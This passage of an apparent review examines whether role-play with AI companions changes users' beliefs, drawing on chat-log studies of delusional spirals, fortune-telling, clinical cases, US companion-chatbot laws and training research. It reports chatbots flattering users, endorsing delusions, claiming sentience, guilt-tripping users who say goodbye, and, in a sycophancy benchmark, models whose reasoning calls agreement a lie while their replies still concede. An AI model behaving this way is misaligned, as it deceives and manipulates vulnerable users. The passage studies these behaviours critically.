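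*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 discussions from the Character.AI forum on Reddit. People's reasons for using particular characters included company and immersion in a favourite fictional world, and the emotional results included attachment and embarrassment. Ma and colleagues describe users as performers and directors at once. A user who is directing knows the scene is fiction, and stepping back to correct the character probably interrupts absorption. In the New York study, some users complained that chatbots became sexual too quickly and spoiled a carefully built storyline.

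Forum posts come from people who like discussing the app. Ma and colleagues collected the top-ranking posts, which probably overrepresent funny or dramatic experiences. A user who slowly became more suspicious of her friends might not have noticed the change, and would have had little reason to post about it.

Attachment alone doesn't seem to make most people believe that the character is real. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. As the make-believe view predicts, the interviewees often described deep attachment while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience.

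### Fortune-telling for fun

In China, many people ask chatbots to tell their fortunes, often half-jokingly. A typical prompt gives the user's time of birth and tells the model to play a master of Bazi, a traditional Chinese fortune-telling system. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,045 social media posts about the practice. One user, told that she would meet her true love that year, asked whether the chatbot could also work out his phone number. About 28% of the posts expressed trust in the predictions, 36% were sceptical and 6% dismissed them.

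Lin and colleagues also interviewed 20 users and watched them try a new reading. Seventeen rated their confidence in some outcome, such as getting a paper accepted, from 0 to 100% before and after. Five gave the same rating both times. The average change was 9.53 points and the largest was 30. (The wording leaves it unclear whether the average includes the five, but it probably does: 162 points shared among 17 people gives exactly 9.53, and no whole number of points shared among 12 does. The 12 whose ratings changed would then have moved by 13.5 points on average.)

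Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the reading. The participants had just spent several minutes thinking aloud about their future in front of a researcher, which could also have changed their confidence. The average size of the changes also doesn't show whether people moved towards the chatbot's predictions.

In the interviews, one participant who was close to resigning asked about career prospects, got the advice not to quit in 2025, and stayed for the time being. Another responded to a warning about kidneys by deciding to go to bed earlier. But the first already had doubts about quitting, and the second mostly worked out alone how to act on the warning. Lin and colleagues relate this to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague statements as accurate descriptions of themselves. They conclude that the readings affected the timing of people's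 actions more than their decisions about what to do.

Sycophancy could plausibly explain these changes. Seventeen users noticed that the model adapted its answers to their tone and expectations. The participant who put off resigning was one of two who expected or readily accepted this, so flattery may still influence people who recognise it. Attachment is a less likely explanation, since users had only just set up the fortune-teller they were consulting.

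Transportation is a weak explanation too. Lin and colleagues didn't measure it, and "your luck will improve in autumn" has little narrative. A horoscope also makes claims about the real world, even if people take it lightly, unlike a ferry price in the fictional Orrowmere. The study is better evidence that a playful setting gives users limited protection against believing claims about their own lives.

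### Nineteen users with delusions

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 19 people for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. These logs show much more dramatic changes in belief. A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite strong evidence against it. The users or their relatives reported that chatbots had harmed the users psychologically, and one user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Many of the users came from a support group for people reporting such harm, and some had already appeared in news stories.

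The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, 81% of the material came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so newer models may behave differently. Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, such as expressing romantic interest. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message, with the three preceding messages as context.

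The table gives the share of messages with each behaviour, averaged across the 19 users so that the longest logs don't dominate, and the number of logs in which it occurred at least five times.

| Behaviour | Share of that side's messages | Logs with at least five |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 19 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 19 |
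| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 19 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 18 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 14 |
| User treats the chatbot as sentient | 20.6% | 19 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 18 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 15 |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Moore and colleagues had people check 20 messages for each code. The checkers agreed with the model on 13 of the 14 messages it had flagged as chatbot claims of sentience, but on only 8 of the 12 it had flagged for user delusions and 4 of the 13 it had flagged for grand significance. The true rates of user delusion and grand significance may therefore be much lower than those in the table, though 20 messages per code is too few to estimate by how much.

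For the sentience rates, Moore and colleagues counted any message in which the chatbot attributed an emotion to itself, including "I love you", and any in which the user asked why it felt angry. Both are normal lines in a romantic role-play. The rates therefore measure how often people and chatbots talked as if the chatbot had feelings, whether or not the user believed it did.

Moore and colleagues applied a stricter rule to delusions. They counted a message only if it seemed to express genuine belief, and they excluded fiction, jokes and most sexual role-play. This makes it less likely that they mistook pretence for delusion, but it also removes messages in which a story might have been leading the user toward a delusion.

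Dupré's article on the research, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026), quotes Moore as saying that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. It is easier to defend the claim that chatbots play a role than the claim that they encourage the spirals, because the logs contain some support for each of the rival explanations.

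**Sycophancy** is the most obvious explanation. About two-thirds of the chatbots' messages contain praise. In one log, a user thought he had found a way to travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared him to Einstein. But praise this common comes before almost everything a user says, whether deluded or sensible, and Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of users who received the same flattery and stayed well.

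**Attachment** is nearly as common. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages at the same point. When users expressed such interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Users' delusional statements, however, fell to about 0.4 times the usual rate. Romance may have replaced talk of physics for a while, or the strict rule on sexual role-play may have kept some statements out of the count. In either case, there is no sign here that users typically followed a declaration of love with an immediate delusional statement.

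**Existing illness** is hard to rule out. In 15 of the 19 logs, the model flagged at least five messages where the user mentioned having a mental disorder. These mentions include self-diagnoses and conditions such as ADHD, which is very different from psychosis. Moore and colleagues had no medical records to check them against.

Selection limits the conclusions this evidence supports. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm and left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so their logs can show what happens in a delusional spiral, but not how often one occurs or whether people who role-play are at greater risk.

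### Does the user or the chatbot lead?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 users' logs to examine how delusional messages follow one another. In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades turn by turn. They measured its strength in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The half-life is the number of turns for the influence to fall by half. The last column is calculated from their estimates.

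| Influence | Strength at first | Half-life in turns | Strength after two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.73 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.57 |

Of the four influences, the user's influence on the chatbot is by far the strongest at first. A user says something delusional and the chatbot agrees at once, as a sycophantic model would. That influence is almost gone two turns later, but by then the chatbot's agreement is part of the transcript it uses to generate its next reply. Averaged over the full logs, the chatbot's influence on its own later messages is the largest.

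Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots merely echo their users by removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model. The model then fitted the logs much worse, which they take as evidence of a feedback loop. They acknowledge that one thing regularly preceding another doesn't prove that it is the cause. For example, if a user hasn't slept and the conversation has turned to the cosmos, both the user and the chatbot may produce more delusional messages for that reason.

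The coding method could also account for some of the chatbot's apparent influence on the user. The language model that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it. If the chatbot had just announced that the user was a prophet, the model would be more likely to label an ambiguous reply such as "I feel it too" as delusional than if it had seen the reply alone.

The analysis by Mehta and colleagues can barely detect absorption in a story. They excluded statements made within a narrative, so a scene counts as non-delusional conversation. Suppose a character tells the user on Monday that the stars choose one person in every generation, and on Tuesday the user says in her own voice that they have chosen her. The model would treat Tuesday's message as the start of the delusion and attribute it to the user.

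### Delusions that began in fiction

Moore and colleagues summarise each log in a few sentences but don't say how many involved role-play. Five of the 19 summaries (26%) clearly describe fiction or role-play, and a few others are borderline, such as one about a user who wrote at length as a prophet. With so few people, the true share among similar users could be anywhere from about 9% to 51%. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 17% of companion users had role-played some scenario. The definitions differ, but these numbers are not evidence that role-players are especially common among people with delusions.

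By contrast, nine of the logs involved AI sentience and nine involved pseudoscientific theories. Several of the theories grew out of brainstorming or discussions of physics, with no plot or characters, so delusional spirals can develop without a story.

In a few cases, though, the content of the belief came from one:

- One user discussed science fiction with the chatbot and came to think that they were a character with supernatural powers, which were "limited here".
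- Another wrote stories about cosmology and had the chatbot play a prophet and help with mystical texts. The user eventually identified the chatbot with one of the beings in those texts.
- A third was writing a screenplay, became attached to a recurring character and had the chatbot play the part. After it produced love letters, the user developed romantic feelings for it.

Moore and colleagues also mention a participant who began by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. It isn't clear which of the summaries describes this participant.

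The cosmology writer is the best example of someone coming to believe a shared story. The being first appeared in the texts, and the user later took it to be present in the chat. Flattery can explain why someone would enjoy being close to a mystical being, but not why it was this particular being, for which the story is the obvious source.

But a story can supply the content of a delusion without causing it. Mehta and colleagues point out that radio and television have long shaped people's delusions without necessarily producing them. A man who believes that a newsreader is sending him messages didn't fall ill because the news was gripping. If the cosmology writer was already becoming ill, an invented being may only have supplied the subject of a belief that might otherwise have been about angels or the neighbours.

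The summary also mentions a deep relationship with the chatbot, so attachment could explain the change. And the user had asked for the role-play, the prophet and the mystical theme, which suggests they were interested in such things from the start. None of this rules out transportation. To tell whether absorption contributed, a researcher would need to know whether the user's belief grew after the most gripping scenes or after the most affectionate conversations, and the three-sentence summary doesn't include that information.

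The screenplay writer is a weaker example because the summary describes the user's feelings but doesn't mention a belief that the character existed. People can fall in love with a character without believing anything false about it, as Ayrin's relationship with Leo shows.

### Cases from psychiatric clinics

Unlike researchers who study donated logs, doctors can examine the patient and ask about earlier episodes. Pierre and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered after treatment in hospital but became ill again three months later, when she had stopped taking her antipsychotic medication and was again using chatbots intensively.

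This case counts against the idea that chatbots only affect people already known to be psychotic. It doesn't establish that the chatbot was the cause, let alone that the story was. The woman had been short of sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis, and she had resumed the stimulant before the second episode. Pierre and colleagues call her chatbot use "immersive", but they mean something closer to long and engrossing use than a score on the Transportation Scale. Grief may be the most important difference between her and a player in Orrowmere, because she badly wanted the story to be true before the chatbot wrote any of it.

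Moore and colleagues also cite Olsen and colleagues (2026), who went through the notes of a large psychiatric service and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Because the notes cover only psychiatric patients, the study can show that chatbots sometimes feature in the problems of people with mental illness, but not how often healthy users develop such problems.

If a high share of a clinic's chatbot-related patients were having their first episode of psychosis, it would be harder to dismiss these cases as relapses, but this would not show that chatbots caused the illness. Psychotic illnesses often begin in early adulthood, and young adults are also among the heaviest users of chatbots, so some of these patients would have become ill that year anyway. Early psychosis may also lead someone to stay up all night talking to a chatbot. And if a hospital runs a special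 programme for first episodes, most of its patients will be having their first episode whatever role chatbots played.

Clinical cases are also a poor guide to ordinary changes in belief. A user who becomes slightly more convinced that betrayed people betray others won't see a psychiatrist about it. Transportation research concerns shifts of a few tenths of a standard deviation in people who are otherwise well. There is no theory that a delusion is simply a much larger shift of the same kind.

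### What would point to transportation in a log

Claims that users first make in fiction are a good place to start looking for belief change. In one message in Moore and colleagues' coding guide, a user in a scene with a character called Dr. Katie Key says that he designed a device to get more energy out of a system than goes in. The guide rightly treats this as fiction. But if the same user, no longer in character, asked the chatbot three weeks later how to patent his device, he would be treating a claim from the story as a claim about the world.

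That sequence is better evidence for transportation than anything in the published summaries, but it can also have other causes. These causes differ in where a claim tends to start and in which claims the user takes up.

| Explanation | Where the claim usually starts | Which claims the user later repeats as true |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | In a scene | Those from gripping scenes, even if they don't flatter or concern the user |
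| Sycophancy | In the user's own messages | Those the chatbot agreed with or praised |
| Attachment | In anything the favourite character says | Those from that character, on dull evenings too |
| Existing illness | In the user's thinking, often before the chats | Those that fit an existing theme, such as being watched |

Dull claims are therefore more informative than exciting ones. If a user comes to believe that she is the chosen one, flattery could always be the reason, but Maren's remark about betrayal isn't flattering. Suppose the user had never said anything like it before the ferry scene. A month later she asks, as herself, whether to lend money to a friend whose husband cheated on her, "because people who've been betrayed do it to others". If the chatbot never repeated the idea in between, its agreement can't be the reason she believes it.

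A user who repeats a claim from her story may have picked it up elsewhere, such as from a podcast. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by searching her messages for similar claims that appeared only in other users' stories. They would then need to compare claims from scenes with claims that the same character made in ordinary conversation. If the user later repeats 8 of 100 claims from scenes and 8 of 100 from ordinary conversation, the story added nothing. If the figures are 8 and 3, something about the story mattered. She may have confused fiction with fact, or the claims in scenes may have come with a memorable example.

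To separate absorption from these possibilities, researchers would have to check whether she kept believing claims from her more absorbing sessions more often. Logs offer only rough signs of absorption, such as how long she stayed in character without stepping out to comment on the plot. A bored user might also stay in character, so asking her a few questions after some sessions would measure absorption much better.

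Discarded replies would help with the opposite problem, in which a user steers the story towards what she already thinks. ChatGPT saves a conversation as a branching tree, and each regenerated reply or edited message starts a new branch. Moore and colleagues had to follow a single branch to get a readable transcript, but the other branches show what the user turned down. If she rejected three versions in which the ferryman was honest and kept the one in which he betrayed her, she was probably already suspicious before the story began.

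This approach works least well for claims of sentience, which appear in many of these logs. "I am conscious" can be a claim about the real world even in the middle of a scene, so there may be no later message in which the user starts treating it as true outside the fiction.

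## Product design choices that could weaken the effect

Besides shaping what the model generates, companion app developers decide what else appears on the screen, when a session ends and how much of the previous session's story the model receives. New York and California now regulate several of these design choices, mostly to protect children and discourage emotional dependence. There is little direct evidence on how these design choices affect users' beliefs, so most of this section relies on experiments with readers and film viewers.

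### Notices that the character is an AI

Since November 2025, companion apps in New York have had to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Alex Bores, a state lawmaker, told the public broadcaster WSKG (2025) that people know they're using an AI but start to treat it as human, and that the reminder is meant to interrupt the feelings they are developing.

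The notice therefore targets attachment, which affects belief because people seldom question a character they are fond of. It could weaken attachment in someone who mistakenly thought a human was writing. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes an online exercise for making friends quickly, which 492 people completed. Either a human or a language model had written the partner's replies in advance. In the more emotional conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human.

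Companion users rarely mistake the chatbot for a person. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot, and a prominent AI notice didn't make it less persuasive. An AI label did make short stories less absorbing for readers in Messingschlager and Appel's study, but those readers were learning something new about the author. Someone who has chatted with a companion most evenings for months learns nothing new from another notice.

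The wording is also too narrow for the claims in the ferry scene. Maren more or less admits to being a program when she says she is conscious, so a user can accept that she isn't human and still believe her. Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, reports that New York's notice must also state that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". That would come closer to addressing her claim, but the published section contains no such requirement. Neither wording gives the user a reason to doubt that betrayed people betray others, since a machine could be right about that.

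### Reminders that interrupt the story

A reminder in the middle of a session might weaken the effect by breaking the user's absorption, even if it tells the user nothing new. Green and Appel describe an experiment by Zwarum and Hall (2012) in which people watched a video while hearing other participants' videos and seeing five unrelated messages from the experimenter on their screens. They were less absorbed than people who watched the same clip without distractions, though the experiment didn't separate the effect of the messages from that of the noise. Hamby and colleagues' number-counting task also reduced absorption.

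These distractions were far more frequent than any legal reminder. Zwarum and Hall's viewers got five messages in one clip, and Hamby's readers counted throughout. A line of text every three hours takes a few seconds to read, and the user can return to the story with her next message. Research on broken-up stories is also of limited relevance to reminders. Green and Appel cite Wang and Calder (2006), among others, for the finding that a story is less absorbing when its parts are in random order, but a reminder doesn't change the order of the plot, and the user can resume where she left off.

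The timing of a reminder could matter more than its wording. In a 2017 study by Bezdek and Gerrig, film viewers' attention was most focused at suspenseful moments. A reminder shown at fixed intervals might appear at a tense point in the story, such as when a character reaches for a knife, or at a quiet one, such as when a character counts salt. At the tense point, there is more absorption for the reminder to break, but the user also has more reason to dismiss it unread.

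A user may also keep identifying with her character after an interruption. Sestir and Green (2010) told some people to watch a film clip as if they were inside it, and others to concentrate on its colour scheme. Those who concentrated on the colours were less absorbed but identified with the character just as much. If role-play works the same way, a user playing a suspicious mapmaker might still distrust the ferryman even when reminders keep pulling her out of the scene.

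None of these results concerns belief. Green and Brock did weaken story-consistent belief by having readers search for hard words, but that task occupied the readers for the whole story.

### Could reminders harm users?

Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who study media and public health, argue in a commentary that there is no clear evidence that reminding users a chatbot is an AI prevents attachment, and that reminders could do harm. Higley reports that many people confide in chatbots because they believe a chatbot, unlike a person, won't judge or tease them. Reminding them of the difference may encourage them to confide more, and sharing intimate details strengthens attachment. Reminders may also sadden people who take comfort in a companion they already know is artificial.

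Their most serious concern is for users who have nobody else. Someone who is reminded that her only companion doesn't exist in this reality might think of leaving this reality to join it. According to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. The two researchers think the risk probably depends on the topic, so a reminder during a fictional sword fight is presumably safer than one while the user is talking about her dead brother.

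The commentary draws on related research and didn't test reminders, and one message can't show that a reminder contributed to a death. But it points to a dilemma for lawmakers, because the distraction experiments suggest that reminders would have to be much more frequent to reduce absorption, and that would also increase any distress they cause.

### Three-hour reminders and two-hour users

New York's reminder rule covers adults as well as children. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines a user as any person who uses an AI companion for personal use in the state. California's 2025 law, SB 243, is narrower because it requires reminders every three hours only for users the app knows are minors, though the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that an app must also identify itself as AI to anyone if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The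 text in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires the reminders to suggest a break as well.

Both states passed further laws for minors in 2026. In September, California's governor signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. On 28 October, New York's governor signed a ban on "unsafe" companion features for minors, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

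| Law | Who it covers | Notices, limits and memory | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Section 1702 | All users | "Not a human" notice at the start and at least every three hours | In force |
| California, SB 243 | Anyone who could take the chatbot for a human | AI notice, with no set interval | In force |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Break and "not human" reminder at least every three hours | In force, but SB 1119 removes it |
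| New York, S. 9051-B | Minors | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions or from more than 12 hours ago | 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Minors | Periodic AI notices; by default, one hour a session, two hours a day and no memory between conversations | 1 July 2027 |

California may require no regular reminders for minors in the first half of 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the old reminder requirement without giving the deletion its own effective date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January, so the old requirement could end then.

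Three hours is also longer than the average user spends on Character.AI in a day, which is about 120 minutes according to the company's court declaration. Someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would stop an hour before the first mid-session reminder. Many people probably split their time across several sessions. Harvard describes a study of 14 Replika users who fitted the app into routines such as lunch or the time before bed, possibly for hours. Two one-hour sessions a day wouldn't trigger a three-hour reminder or exceed either of California's new limits.

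Some people use chatbots much more than the average user, and they may be the ones who most need protection. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 404 people in which session length was linked to loneliness through problematic use. A three-hour interval might be defensible as a safeguard for this group, but it would do almost nothing to make ordinary role-play less absorbing.

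### Breaks and time limits

A time limit reduces exposure, so the user comes across fewer of Maren's claims and the story has less opportunity to build on them.

The earlier illustration of small shifts adding up can also show what a limit on playing time might achieve. Suppose every hour of play moves a belief by 0.05 standard deviations, and a tenth of the remaining shift fades each day. A user who plays for two hours every evening levels off at a shift of 1.00 standard deviations, and one who plays for one hour every evening levels off at 0.50. Playing for two hours every other evening gives 0.53. With these invented numbers, the shift depends heavily on total playing time and hardly at all on how that time is spaced. A ten-minute break would change nothing if the user still played for just as long, unless it made the rest of the evening less absorbing.

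The multi-week trials of companion chatbots didn't test a maximum amount of use, so they don't show whether real limits work like this.

Users can ignore suggested breaks. *Designing for the Moment* (2026) tested prompts for one-minute activities in areas such as healthy eating. Reminders every two hours helped some people, but were so easy to ignore that most never went back to them. People also skipped activities that seemed too disruptive to what they were doing. Absorbed users would presumably mind the disruption most, so suggested breaks are likely to fail in the sessions where they are most needed.

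The character may also discourage users from taking the break. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics kept people chatting longer. If the app enforces a limit, the session ends regardless of what the character says.

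Enforced limits also have drawbacks. A limit could cut a teenager off in the middle of a painful conversation. It could also interrupt a story at a suspenseful moment, such as when the ferryman turns round, which might leave her thinking about him until the next day. California's two-hour limit applies only to the chatbots of a single company, so she could continue on a rival's app.

Character.AI went beyond time limits in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day in the meantime. It then introduced Stories, a format in which teenagers choose their way through a guided plot. Without endless private conversation, they have much less opportunity to become attached, but people can be just as absorbed in a story that offers them a few choices.

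New York's law for minors does nearly the reverse. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars a companion from suggesting to a minor that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or capable of human emotions. Read literally, that rules out Maren even in a scene everyone knows is invented.

### Keeping advice out of the story

An app could show scenes on a dark background and everything else on a white one, or make users leave the scene before the model answers questions about their real lives. Either choice would help counter the last step of the proposed mechanism, in which people remember a claim but forget whether it came from a story. Users would also be less likely to extend their trust in the chatbot's practical advice to its fiction.

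Experiments on fiction labels give little reason to expect that labels would weaken the effect, but they labelled a whole story at once. Marking each message would give the user more information. If the user asks Maren, in character, what to take for a migraine, the app could move the question to the white screen and answer it there without Maren's name or voice. A month later, the user would be more likely to remember whether a herb mentioned in the chat was medical advice or something Maren said as a healer. This prediction comes from memory research, not from studies of companion apps.

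The remark about betrayal is harder to handle because it belongs in the scene, so the app would correctly mark it as story. Yet readers in Gerrig and Prentice's study picked up claims of this kind from texts they knew were fiction. Separating story from the rest of the chat should therefore protect users better from misplaced advice than from the lessons of a plot. Users who learn that the dark screen marks fiction may also wrongly assume that statements on the white screen have been checked.

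Some people would lose what they value most about these chats. A user might rehearse a quarrel with her sister by having the mapmaker confront a rival, using the story to think about her own life. The mental health app Betwixt is built on combining stories with self-reflection in this way.

### Limits on what the chatbot remembers

Memory lets a character bring the user's own life into the plot, which could strengthen attachment and psychological closeness. Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, cites studies in which people felt closer to AI systems with memory even though they knew the systems were artificial. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends clear ways to delete memories, restart the relationship and leave without guilt. This work is about emotional bonds, so it leaves open whether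 a character with less memory is less persuasive.

Deleting past scenes from the model's memory may have only a modest effect on belief, because it prevents repetition but doesn't undo what the user has already learned. If the app deletes the ferry crossing, for example, the model can no longer refer to it, but the user still remembers what Maren said about betrayed people.

The two states' limits on memory would affect a long role-play quite differently. From January, a companion in New York won't be allowed to use what a minor told it about personal matters in an earlier session. Maren could presumably still remember plot details such as the price of the ferry, but not the user's quarrel with her sister, so the plot would continue without its connection to the user's life.

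California's default turns off memory between conversations, except that 16- and 17-year-olds may reopen a stored conversation as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. A 17-year-old who keeps all of Orrowmere in one conversation could therefore carry on much as before.

Users can also get around a limit by typing a summary of the story so far, which might strengthen the effect. Someone who writes "Maren taught me that the betrayed always betray" has restated the claim in her own words, and old experiments on arguing in role suggest that people are good at convincing themselves.

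Making a companion like Maren forget past chats could be cruel to an adult user. A user who told Maren in March that her father had died would have to say so again in April, or be asked how he is.

### Why reflection may backfire

Bhat, who surveyed 344 Character.AI users, proposes prompts that make people reflect on their role-play, which seems mild and sensible. For example, the app might ask at the end of a session, "Did tonight's story remind you of anything in your own life?"

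Hamby and colleagues' work suggests that this question could strengthen the story's effect on belief. They studied retrospective reflection, in which a story evokes memories that support the beliefs it implies. In their studies, this reflection appeared to mediate the effect of transportation on belief. The user who has just left the ferry might think of a colleague who was cheated by a business partner and later cheated someone else. She would then have a real example to support Maren's claim, instead of only an invented ferryman, and remembering that Orrowmere is fiction wouldn't make her discount it.

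The evidence is correlational, and people who already agreed with a story may have had more memories that fitted it. But reflection prompts might strengthen the effect, and that possibility is serious enough that a company should test them before adding them as a safety feature.

A better prompt would ask for memories that don't fit the claim, such as someone who was betrayed and stayed loyal. Such memories can make people more critical of a story, much as correcting a text helped the readers Rapp and colleagues studied. But the app would first have to pick out the claim. Maren makes dozens of remarks in an evening, and a prompt about the wrong one might draw the user's attention to an idea she had barely noticed. Asking the user only to sort the evening's claims into story and advice would avoid this, though it sounds tedious.

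Many users will think back over the story without being prompted. Slater and colleagues use the term "retrospective imaginative involvement" for continuing to think about a story's world after the story ends, for instance by inventing a different ending. People who are easily absorbed do this more. In a companion chat, they can also go back and play the new ending.

### Adults who want to be absorbed

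Most of these measures make more sense for a 14-year-old than for a 40-year-old. Adults choose role-play because it is absorbing, and a reminder that works by breaking that absorption removes the reason they chose it. Few people would accept regular reminders in a novel that its characters are fictional. There is also no good evidence that moderate use does harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that in the 21-day trial comparing a companion chatbot with word games, the word games were more habit-forming four weeks after the study.

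Users who choose a story don't necessarily choose its effects. A user can want to spend an evening in a story set on a ferry without wanting to trust her friends less, and she may not notice that her trust in them has fallen. People may also keep choosing something after it has stopped being good for them. In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots made people more attached even as the conversations became less appealing. They add that novelty also wears off in healthy human relationships, so this pattern needn't be a bad sign.

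*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the study did not assign participants to keep or drop their companions.

Neither study measured absorption or what people came to believe from a story. The studies give reason to worry about heavy reliance on a companion, but only weak support for interrupting an adult's adventure. Adults would lose less from measures that don't interrupt the story, such as a separate place for advice, memories they can delete and time limits they set for themselves.

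The new laws for minors will also affect some adults. Adam's Law requires companies either to find out each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. New York's ban applies to every user unless the company has checked that she isn't a minor. An adult who wants to spend three hours in Orrowmere may first have to let the app check her age.

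## Training choices that could weaken the effect

Unlike notices and time limits, training changes the lines the model generates for Maren, so it could remove a false claim before the user reads it. But much of the training that currently makes a model a good role-play partner works against this.

### How training produces an agreeable partner

A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, so it can write as a pirate as readily as a helpful assistant. Companies then train it further, partly by having people or another model rate alternative replies and training the model to favor the kind rated higher. Suppose a user complains that her friends don't deserve her. If raters tend to prefer replies that take her side, the model learns to side with users, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. In a 2023 study of these ratings, Sharma and colleagues found that agreement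 with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users found absurdly flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the replies more agreeable. Most of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from users with delusions also came from GPT-4o.

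Rewarding engagement could have a similar effect. If a company trained a companion on how long people stay, training would favour replies that keep a user up over replies that let her go to bed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Training for warmth, which is much of what companion apps sell, may also be a problem. *Pander Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of sycophancy, cites an April 2026 paper in *Nature* whose title reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

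Role-play developers also reward staying in character. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, built from 19 novels, that puts the same question to a character at different points in the story. For example, if a former bully asks Harry Potter for help, he should refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle and accept near the end. A language model scores each reply against a reference answer. Song and colleagues also trained models on pairs of replies, in which the better reply suits the character at that point in the story and the worse one suits the same character at a different point.

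The role-play benchmark cites Green and Brock in explaining that a role-play partner should sustain the user's engagement with the story, so absorption is part of the goal. Its scores measure fidelity to the character, not whether the character's claims are true. *Don Quixote* is one of the test novels, and a model playing Don Quixote would presumably lose points for recognising too early that the giants are windmills. That is fair for a test of acting, but training a model only on such scores would not teach it to treat a false claim about giants differently from a false claim about migraine.

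### Sycophancy over many turns

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who is confidently wrong. The simulated user had to make a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns, and could never concede. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed a factual error, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and half assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false claim in its own voice.

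| Model | False facts: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include a few questions (2% to 8%) that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, which may have biased its result, though a human checker agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts.

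Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them. This result is more relevant to companion chats, because few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. A user who is hurt when Maren contradicts her is making an emotional appeal, even if she doesn't mean to.

Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures. In the traffic-light conversation, training DeepSeek on more facts about traffic lights wouldn't have helped, because its reasoning already described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, which the reply left out.

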